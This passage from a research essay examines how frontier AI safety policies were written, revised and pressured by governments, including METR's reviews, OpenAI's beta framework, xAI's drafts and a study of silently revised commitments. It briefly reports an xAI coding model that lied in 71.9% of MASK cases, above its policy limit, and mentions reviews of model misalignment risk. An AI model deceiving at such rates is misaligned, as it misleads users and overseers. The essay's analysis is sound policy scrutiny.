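People who helped write a policy may be reluctant to find fault with it. METR also has a reason to want frontier AI safety policies to succeed, since it credits itself with introducing the idea. If Anthropic's policy proved badly designed, METR's reputation would suffer too.

METR's record suggests that it is at least willing to criticize Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was low. But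 it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

This is a fairly good reply to the charge that METR cannot criticize a company it once advised. It answers the original objection less convincingly, because METR was reviewing Anthropic's evidence that its models were safe, not the design of its policy. METR could judge that evidence strictly and still be too generous about the policy's thresholds. The objection is strongest for the 2023 autonomy tests, which METR is known to have helped design, and weaker for thresholds that Anthropic wrote later, unless METR advised on those too.

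SaferAI is in a similar position, since it helped G42 with its policy and has also scored the policies of AI companies. Such overlaps would be hard to avoid entirely in a field with so few experts. An adviser may also remember what a provision was for, which a complete outsider would not know, and notice when a company keeps to the wording but abandons the purpose. However, nobody else can check that memory unless the adviser wrote it down at the time and later published it.

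### Published reviews and unpublished advice

For Version 1.0, readers have only the names of some advisers and a few sentences of thanks. METR's October 2026 review shows what else the public could have learned about the 2023 advice. It is dated and names its three authors. Jurkovic and colleagues say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, including clarifications and improvements to its methodology, and says its conclusions stayed the same.

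An earlier review left an even more detailed record. In May 2026 METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February report, each with an appendix on the process and the differences between them. METR wrote the update in anticipation of changes Anthropic was going to make to the report, and promised another update if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Readers could compare METR's criticism with Anthropic's revision. If ARC Evals and Anthropic had published similar material in 2023, it would be much easier to tell how the advice affected the policy.

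METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Version 1.0 gives readers no such account of the advice Anthropic received or declined.

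Secrecy seems harder to justify for advice on a policy than for evidence about a model, because the final policy is public and a comment on when to pause or who should approve changes need not reveal anything about how a company trains its models. Comments on security could be more sensitive. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels, which covers its relationships with AI companies and its policy work as well as access to unreleased models. This shows that METR treats policy work as something that may need protection, though it doesn't establish that METR is withholding its 2023 advice for this reason.

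A developer's employees would also know what outside advisers told the company, but what employees may discuss with evaluators is disputed. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute OpenAI's account. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* says that one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job.

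## Pressure from governments to write and publish policies

Governments began asking AI companies for public promises before any company had published a safety policy. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to share information about risks, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, help users recognize AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to large social problems.

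A company could keep all eight commitments without having a safety policy, because none of them involved naming a capability threshold or saying when it would stop. The wording was also often too vague to show what a commitment was for or what would satisfy it, so Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 54% overall and 17% on the security of model weights. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, since it may have done the work without publishing any evidence.

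Wang and colleagues also describe a change in scope. In July the commitments applied to models more powerful than any on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House applied them instead to models more powerful than the signatory's best existing model. The change was probably made because the July wording would have placed almost no obligations on a company well behind the leaders.

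### The UK request and the replies

In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to outline their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published replies on 27 October, and the government added a reply from Inflection late. The request covered nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling
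- model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses)
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including for model weights
- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controls and audits of training data

The first area, capability scaling, led toward safety policies. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explained that a company would say in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. This is close to what ARC Evals was promoting as a "responsible scaling policy", and the government acknowledged that several companies were already putting it into practice.

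On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which described practices in all nine areas. The government offered the paper as a reference for companies writing their policies and for people reading them, and said it was not policy that anyone had to enact. On the page that collects the replies, the government said it had asked for the policies to make companies more transparent and help them share good practice. Neither the paper nor that page reproduces the request. Since the government had asked companies only to "outline" their policies, a company without one could answer by describing its existing work.

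### OpenAI's reply as a progress report

OpenAI did not yet have a safety policy to outline, so its reply described the one it was writing (OpenAI, 2023). The company intended to track risks from cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. The policy would set up a governance structure, explain how OpenAI tested and monitored its models, and provide "a spectrum of actions" against catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI also said it would use lessons from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that had reviewed GPT-4 before its release, but did not specify those lessons.

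In a separate announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI gave the job of writing the policy to a new team under Aleksander Madry. It linked the announcement to the UK summit and to its July commitments to the White House.

OpenAI (2023) published the Preparedness Framework (Beta) on 18 December, less than two months later. The framework kept the four risk categories, expanded the chemical and biological one to cover radiological and nuclear threats, and replaced the vague "spectrum of actions" with rules. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI had therefore settled on the categories by October, but the reply doesn't show when or why OpenAI chose the cutoffs.

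The one clear statement of intent in OpenAI's reply is that its framework would apply however a model's capabilities arose. It said it was avoiding the name "responsible scaling policy" because capabilities can rise dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. Anthropic said in a footnote to its own reply that by "scaling" it meant algorithmic improvements as well as growth in computing power, so the two companies disagreed more about the word than about what their policies should cover. Both gave these explanations in response to the UK's request.

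OpenAI seems to have edited its reply afterward, which an agency couldn't do to a notice in the Federal Register. Readers in October 2023 quoted the reply as calling the planned document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the same October date but uses "Preparedness Framework" throughout, with no note about the change. The edit is probably harmless, but someone who relied on the later copy would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had chosen that name by October.

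### Two assessments of the replies

A group of 15 researchers led from Cambridge scored the six original replies within days. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, counted 42 practices in the government's paper and gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing. At least two people checked every score.

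Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, ranked the companies' replies but did not score them. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares called most of the government's requests fine but said they should have included a demand for independent risk assessments. Soares thought none of the replies came close to adequate.

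| Company | Capability scaling in October 2023 | Cambridge score | Soares's rank | First safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy already published | 82% | 1 | September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Preparing its approach | 75% | 3 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy | 75% | 4 | Around February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Writing a policy | 74% | 2 | December 2023 |
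| Amazon | No policy released | 58% | 5 | Around February 2025 |
| Meta | No policy released | 48% | 6 | Around February 2025 |

The Cambridge scores measure how well the replies matched a government paper that came out on the same day. If the companies saw only the nine headings, they may have lost points for not mentioning practices nobody had asked them about. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, where it seemed to think the government meant users' data rather than training data in general. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the government had worded the practice too broadly.

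They also noticed that OpenAI had not said in its plan whether it would set risk thresholds in advance, require more safeguards at each one, or prepare to pause. The December framework did include thresholds with consequences. OpenAI may have added them in response to the criticism, but it could just as easily have planned them all along.

MIRI published a better account of its own drafting. Its post includes Soares's original ranking, which put Microsoft above Google DeepMind, and names Matthew Gray as the person who objected. Gray, who had read the replies more closely, argued that DeepMind had done at least as well in all nine areas and had explicitly considered catastrophic misuse, which Microsoft never mentioned.

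### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each explicitly promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the following summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The UK Government updated its page on the commitments that month to add signatories.

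The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

They also agreed to explain how they had decided on their thresholds, to publish their reasons if their approach later changed, and to say how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public helped to assess whether the framework was adequate. A company could keep this last promise by stating that it had consulted nobody. Even so, companies that followed the text closely would have produced much of the record of intent that the 2023 policies lack.

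*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published policies in September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Several more companies published policies around the Paris deadline. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a policy, over half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

By then, twenty companies had signed, including the four that joined after Seoul, but eight had still not published the kind of safety policy they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed no policy for six of them: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)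 points out that the eight included all three Chinese signatories.

The promise required more than publishing a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept it by 10 February. These included Meta, which published a policy around that time, and xAI, whose policy was still a draft. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

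OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), its report to the Paris summit, linked to the December 2023 Beta and promised a revised version based partly on "expert feedback", without naming the experts. It did name outsiders who had tested OpenAI's models, including METR, Apollo Research, and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. But the Seoul text also included a request to say who helped assess the framework itself, and on that point the update mentions only the "expert feedback".

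The companies did not do much better at explaining their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve policies scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Unless a company defines this, readers can't check whether its thresholds are in the right place.

### Legal duties to publish and justify

When the voluntary Seoul commitments came out, Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory ones. The department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to the magazine's article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The European Union, California and New York have since turned parts of the voluntary approach into law.

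#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which itself went through a long public drafting process. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the regulator, the EU AI Office, a framework that meets the Code's criteria. METR quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

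The Code also requires signatories to include a changelog with each update, describing how and why the framework changed. This is close to what a later reader would want, but the company's obligation is to give the full document to the regulator, so the public may never see the best explanation of a change.

#### California and New York

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53 requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains models above a certain computing threshold. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

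An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law's justification rule goes further than anything the White House or the UK asked for in 2023.

The rule has a gap, though, because it requires companies to justify only changes. If it had been in force when Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024, the company might have had to explain the new interval, but not why it had first chosen three months. A company can also use the 30 days to hear objections before it writes down its reasons.

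Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework and to publish any material modifications, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that it lets a new state office make rules. The public would probably be able to comment on the office's rules, but not on a company's framework. Neither state's law nor the EU Code requires developers to consult the public before adopting or changing their frameworks.

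#### Which document the law covers

A company can also choose which of its documents has to meet these requirements. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with California's law and the EU Code. It still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that framework includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. In the newer document, OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies and says it will update the text as regulations change.

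If regulators accept this division, OpenAI might have to justify changes to the governance framework but not to stricter practices that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. Companies are freest to drop the practices that go beyond the law, so the record of how those practices changed may have the weakest legal protection. Anthropic's use of separate compliance documents raises the same problem.

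### The White House accord of 2026

The US federal government returned to voluntary promises from AI companies in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the 29th, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

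The accord concerns oversight within each company more than published policies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarized it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the companies were to police themselves. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

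On 3 December, the leaders of the administration's AI task force and of the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

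Controls, audits and board reviews do not by themselves require a company to publish its reasons or consult the public, but they could improve its private record of those reasons. An auditor deciding whether a control works will probably ask what it is for, and someone at the company will have to write an answer.

### How much the pressure explains

The case for government influence is weakest for Anthropic. The company published its policy more than a month before it replied to the UK, and it had taken the design from ARC Evals and Paul Christiano. But Donelan made the request in September, the same month the policy came out, and the government's announcement gives no exact date, so the request may have reached Anthropic first. Version 1.0 of the policy also acknowledged government proposals in general.

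Anthropic's explanation leaves it unclear whether the British government influenced its decision to publish a policy. The company wrote that it was heartened by the government's support for capability scaling, agreed that such a protocol was key, and wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. It then wrote that "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" most naturally refers to Anthropic's wish that others would follow, but it could also refer in part to the government's support.

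Companies also influenced governments. The Seoul commitments took inspiration from policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. A clause in a 2025 policy that resembles the governments' wording might therefore have come from ARC Evals, through Anthropic and then the Seoul commitments.

The summit probably affected when OpenAI announced its plans. But OpenAI might have had a policy even without the summit, since its closest competitor had published one a month earlier.

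The case for government influence is much stronger for the companies that published around February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft answered the UK's request in October 2023 without publishing a policy of their own, then published one around the date they had agreed to in Seoul. More capable models, approaching EU rules and a wish to keep up with competitors might explain why they wrote policies at all, but not why so many appeared at about the same time. A specific promise with a date seems to have achieved more than a request to outline existing policies, but eight signatories still had no such policy in late 2025.

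A deadline does little to explain why a company chose a particular threshold, and the discussions that might have covered this were largely private. In May 2023 the President and Vice President met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the companies' request, the White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats. The White House disclosed both meetings in its July fact sheet, but not what anyone proposed or rejected. Two of the eight commitments concerned security, so the second meeting may have shaped them, or the companies may have used it to ask for help with threats they already faced.

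The Seoul text even provides for private advice. It calls on companies to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and lets them share sensitive details with those governments without publishing them. This secrecy is reasonable for a threshold on biological weapons, because a full explanation could help an attacker. But if a government persuades a company to raise or lower such a threshold, the company may publish the new threshold without mentioning the conversation. By contrast, an American agency that received advice of central relevance while writing a rule would usually have to put it in the docket.

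## Beta and draft versions, and how they differed from the final texts

OpenAI called its first safety policy a beta, and xAI called its first one a draft. Google DeepMind used neither word but described its first version as a pilot. When a US agency publishes a proposed rule, readers know that it isn't binding yet and that the final rule may differ. The companies were less clear about the status of their provisional policies, so a reader first has to work out whether each one applied at all.

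### What "Beta" meant at OpenAI

OpenAI did not define "beta" in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The word appears in the title and page headers, while in the text OpenAI calls the framework "a living document". The rules read as if they applied immediately, because OpenAI wrote that it was now adding three baselines to its existing safety work, for security, deployment and development, and gave no later start date.

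At least one reader took the beta label to mean that the policy was unfinished. On the day the policy came out, Stein-Perlman (2023) wrote in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* that it was too early to celebrate but that he expected to be happy with the finished version.

OpenAI used the beta before replacing it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of the next version, listed six releases for which the company had already published findings under the framework, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Two months earlier, in its report to the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) had written that the framework "guides the safe deployment of our most advanced models".

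Parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) were not ready in December 2023. OpenAI called its risk levels speculative and left the details of its tests to a scorecard, which it filled with made-up examples. One compared a model with a human baseline as "X% vs Y%". Readers knew that OpenAI would not deploy a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, but not which test results would put a model above that level.

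The beta lasted almost 16 months, until 15 April 2025, which was longer than the almost 13 months that Anthropic's Version 1.0 lasted with no provisional label. OpenAI called the replacement Version 2 but still described it as a living document and expected to keep updating it, so it was hardly more final than the beta. In rulemaking terms, the beta was closer to an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still open to changing it, than to a proposed rule.

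Traces of an earlier draft survive in a written statement to the US Senate by Madry, whose team was writing the framework. He described the framework as still in development, and several of his sentences reappear in the beta almost word for word. The small differences aren't evidence of intent, but they show that OpenAI had settled some of the introduction before it published anything.

### Reasons printed beside the risk levels

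OpenAI's beta defined four levels of risk in each of four categories and printed a "rationale for threshold" beside each of the 16 definitions. A later reader would want this in every safety policy, because it records the reasons for particular provisions at the time they were adopted.

For example, a model could stay at the "low" level for cybersecurity even if it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI explained that it had left out vulnerability discovery on purpose, because at that stage the harm came mainly from building an exploit and using it against a target.

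The rationales also make it easier to see what a revision removed. In the beta, a model reached the "high" level for weapons if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, even a weak one. OpenAI explained that a weak novel threat was a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, against which defenses such as vaccines would be much weaker or nonexistent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is Version 2, limits the "High" threshold to helping novices with known threats. Help for experts counts only at "Critical", and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. Version 2 includes a passage explaining the changes to the risk categories, but that passage does not discuss this one.

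A company can also change a threshold and keep the old explanation. In the 2023 beta, the "critical" level for cybersecurity required a model that could find and develop exploits "across all software projects". Version 2, from 2025, requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", a threshold a model could reach sooner. The explanation beside it still concerns the danger of exploits "for all software", so it is a poor guide to the new threshold.

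OpenAI explained why it would be dangerous for a model to speed up skilled attackers, but never why it used a doubling of their speed as its example of "medium" risk. It also never explained why it set the cutoff for deployment at "medium" and the cutoff for further development at "high", although the policy's restrictions depended mostly on these two cutoffs.

### OpenAI's procedure for changing the beta

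Under the beta, any team at OpenAI could propose a change by submitting the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff from across the company, assessed the proposal's merits. The group's chair then forwarded the proposal to OpenAI's leadership with draft next steps and a rationale, and copied the board and the team responsible for the framework. The chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership could also decide without the group.

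If staff followed this procedure properly, they would produce dated wording, evidence, reasons and an identified decision-maker, which is much of what an agency puts in a docket. They would have to record the evidence against a change even if nobody had objected to it. But OpenAI promised to make these documents visible only to the board and within the company, with redactions where necessary. If staff followed the procedure when they replaced the beta, OpenAI has a file containing answers to many of the questions above.

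In Version 2, OpenAI summarized the update for the public. It gave four general reasons for the update, such as the need for faster tests now that it was releasing models more often. It also added a change log with twelve items and credited a few outside sources for particular ideas. In the log, OpenAI gave specific reasons for some changes, including its decision to handle persuasion elsewhere, but other items only describe the new text.

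OpenAI said it removed the levels "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is puzzling, since "medium" was the highest risk at which it could deploy a model under the beta. The company probably meant that a model below "high" needed no special safeguards, whether it was rated "low" or "medium". Even so, the beta required safeguards to reduce a higher risk to "medium". Version 2 instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient, subject to leadership's final decision.

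### Google DeepMind's pilot

Google DeepMind numbered its first version 1.0, which suggests a finished product, but described it more tentatively than OpenAI had described its beta. In the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote, "We are piloting this initial version", and described the text as exploratory and based on preliminary research. In its launch post of 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of existing models and that it aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

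So for the policy's first months, the company did not claim to be following all of it. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the text often uses "aim" and never "commit". Because the policy states aims rather than commitments, the company has less to go back on in the next version.

Google DeepMind released Version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, around the time it had hoped to finish implementing the first version. It kept the tentative wording after the pilot. In Version 3.0, from September 2025, it still expected the framework "to evolve substantially", the same words it used in 2024, so readers can't use such phrases to tell a trial version from an established one.

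### xAI's drafts and the missed date

xAI's policy was provisional in a stronger sense. The text that xAI published on 10 February 2025, around the Paris summit deadline, had the word "draft" printed across its pages. xAI expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and planned to release an updated version within three months. It did not list the models then in development, so outsiders could not tell which later releases the draft would cover.

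Most of the thresholds were placeholders. On a test of practical virology skills, for example, xAI gave the threshold as "X% (e.g. 15%)". It noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1% and that the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. Since existing models already scored far above 15%, the limit would make more sense if it applied to a model whose safeguards make it refuse questions, rather than to what the model knows. xAI did write that safeguards were adequate "only if" Grok, its model, performed within the thresholds, which supports this reading, but it never said whether it meant the score with or without safeguards.

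Ten days later xAI replaced the draft with another, which it still called its "first draft iteration" and still promised to update within three months. The only substantive change was a new exception that allowed Grok to answer otherwise restricted requests for information that was already easily available, including through an internet search. There are sensible reasons for such an exception, since withholding information that people can easily find elsewhere protects nobody. The two surviving drafts show that xAI added the exception during those ten days, but xAI did not explain it.

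The three months ended in May. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), a nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, reported that xAI still had only a "current draft safety framework". The next version xAI (2025) published is dated 20 August, three months late even if the deadline is counted from the second draft.

In the August text, xAI removed the draft label and the restriction to future models, and replaced some placeholders with numbers. The company would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI listed five critical steps at which its models should withhold detailed help.

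Other provisions became weaker. In the drafts, xAI said that if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement and take other steps, potentially including shutting down the system involved. The August version says xAI "may notify" law enforcement if it determines this is warranted, and "may" shut down the system. The August version also dropped the sentence that made safeguards adequate only within the thresholds, along with the example thresholds for virology and the other tests of dangerous knowledge.

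A 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls the loss of these thresholds the biggest difference between the two texts. It suggests that xAI may have dropped the biology and chemistry thresholds because it was now relying on safeguards and no longer needed to show that its models lacked dangerous skills. For cybersecurity, xAI may have dropped the example thresholds because its latest model already scored well above them. Both explanations are plausible, and xAI could have briefly confirmed or denied them. As a signatory of the Seoul commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published in 2024, it had promised to give reasons for changes to its approach.

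The final policy was not reliable either. According to the same post, about a week after xAI dropped the word "draft," it released a coding model that lied in 71.9% of cases on MASK, although the policy's limit was 50%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than its predecessor and that few people would use it as a general assistant, but the policy contained no exception for either reason.

xAI has revised the text twice more. In December 2025 xAI (2025) gave it a new name and stated that it complied with California's law, and another version by xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June.

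### How much of a revision the company announces

All these comparisons require a reader to put two texts side by side. Most people rely on the company's own account of what it changed, which can be a change log, a redline or an announcement. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how complete these accounts are. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety policies and compared successive ones in several steps:

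1. List every commitment in the older version, meaning any statement of what the company will or may do.
2. Find its counterpart in the newer version, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or removed it. Then list the commitments that are new.
3. Keep only the material changes, which alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.
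4. Check each material change against the company's account of the revision.

A change counts as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It counts as partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. From these counts Zhu calculates two rates:

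strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the beta and Version 2. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. For the partly announced changes, OpenAI named the area that changed but did not explain what was different. The share of unannounced changes is 57% if these 14 are included (the strict rate) and 24% if they are not (the lenient rate).

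| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to Version 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, Version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | No account | No account | No account | Undefined | Undefined |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 34 | No account | No account | No account | Undefined | Undefined |

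Zhu found no explanation from xAI for any of its revisions, so a rate can't be calculated. This is worse than a high rate for readers who rely on the company's explanations.

The strict count gives almost the same figure for OpenAI, which was replacing a beta, as for Anthropic, which was replacing an ordinary numbered version. Two revisions are too few to establish much, and each figure is uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction. Still, they give no sign that a company accounts for its changes more carefully when it has said in advance that the text is provisional.

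#### A commitment on outside access

In the beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, so that more people could test them. The nearest provision in Version 2 commits OpenAI only to working with third parties "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and does not mention governments. Zhu found no mention of the change in the log's twelve items or in the announcement.

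The new clause doesn't mean OpenAI had stopped giving outsiders access. The company's February 2025 report had named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes among its testers. OpenAI may have thought the clause described the same practice more precisely, or it may have wanted the freedom to stop. Readers could not have learned of the change in wording from the change log alone.

Zhu also changed the coding of this example, first recording the commitment as removed, then as weakened after deciding that the looser clause was its counterpart. Many such decisions are debatable. For instance, Zhu found that Anthropic silently replaced its general promise to pause in Version 2.0 with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause some training until security was adequate, so Anthropic had only cut the commitment back.

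#### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu fully traced eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. Across these, 64% of changes were silent on the strict count and 30% on the lenient count. Companies also seemed less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies apparently mentioned the affected area about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they had weakened a commitment.

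Zhu, who designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test, was the only human coder. The others were all versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies were under study. The models' coding matched Zhu's well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced a change. On that second question, two models' agreement with Zhu was below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

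The lenient rates are less reliable than the strict ones. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the overall lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore safer to say that OpenAI's change log did not identify about half the changes than that exactly ten went unmentioned. Counting whole sections of a policy instead of single commitments also lowers the overall strict rate, to 49%.

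Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. People who write change logs may simply be more eager to describe the new features they worked on. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other kinds of standards, so whether US agencies would do better by the same measure is unclear.

Even an announced change may reveal little about the intent behind it, because Zhu asked only whether a company had identified its changes, not whether it had explained them. A company could get the best score, zero, by publishing a redline that gave no reasons.

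### What a provisional label adds

The main benefit of publishing a beta or draft is that it preserves an earlier text for comparison. Readers can compare xAI's dated drafts and see that "would immediately notify" became "may notify", and OpenAI's beta preserves 16 explanations that would otherwise be hard to reconstruct. Any dated version has the same benefit, even if the company doesn't call it provisional, but only if somebody keeps a copy. Zhu had to get xAI's first draft from the Internet Archive.

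xAI replaced its August policy two days after publication without changing the date on the document. The new version no longer included "AISI", the abbreviation of a government AI institute, among the organizations xAI credited with helping to identify the critical steps toward a biological weapon. Zhu did not count the edit as material, since no commitment changed, but it removed part of the record of who had advised xAI.

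Labeling a policy a beta or draft can make the company's intent harder to judge. A company that drops a promise from an ordinary policy at least has to explain why it changed its mind, but one that drops a promise from a beta can say it was only a trial, and nobody can check that unless the company gave its reasons at the time. When a regulatory agency changes a proposed rule, it has to explain how the final rule relates to the draft and to the comments it received. OpenAI and xAI did not promise the public such an explanation when they labeled their texts provisional.

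## Requests for feedback and what happened to the comments

In Version 1.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic welcomed input from "other groups working on AI risk assessment and safety/security measures". The invitation was to specialists more than to the public. Anthropic did not say where to send the input, by when, or what it would do with it, although elsewhere in the document it gave users an email address for reporting harmful outputs. Google DeepMind expected its 2024 pilot to evolve as the company worked with industry, academia and government, which also falls well short of asking for comments.

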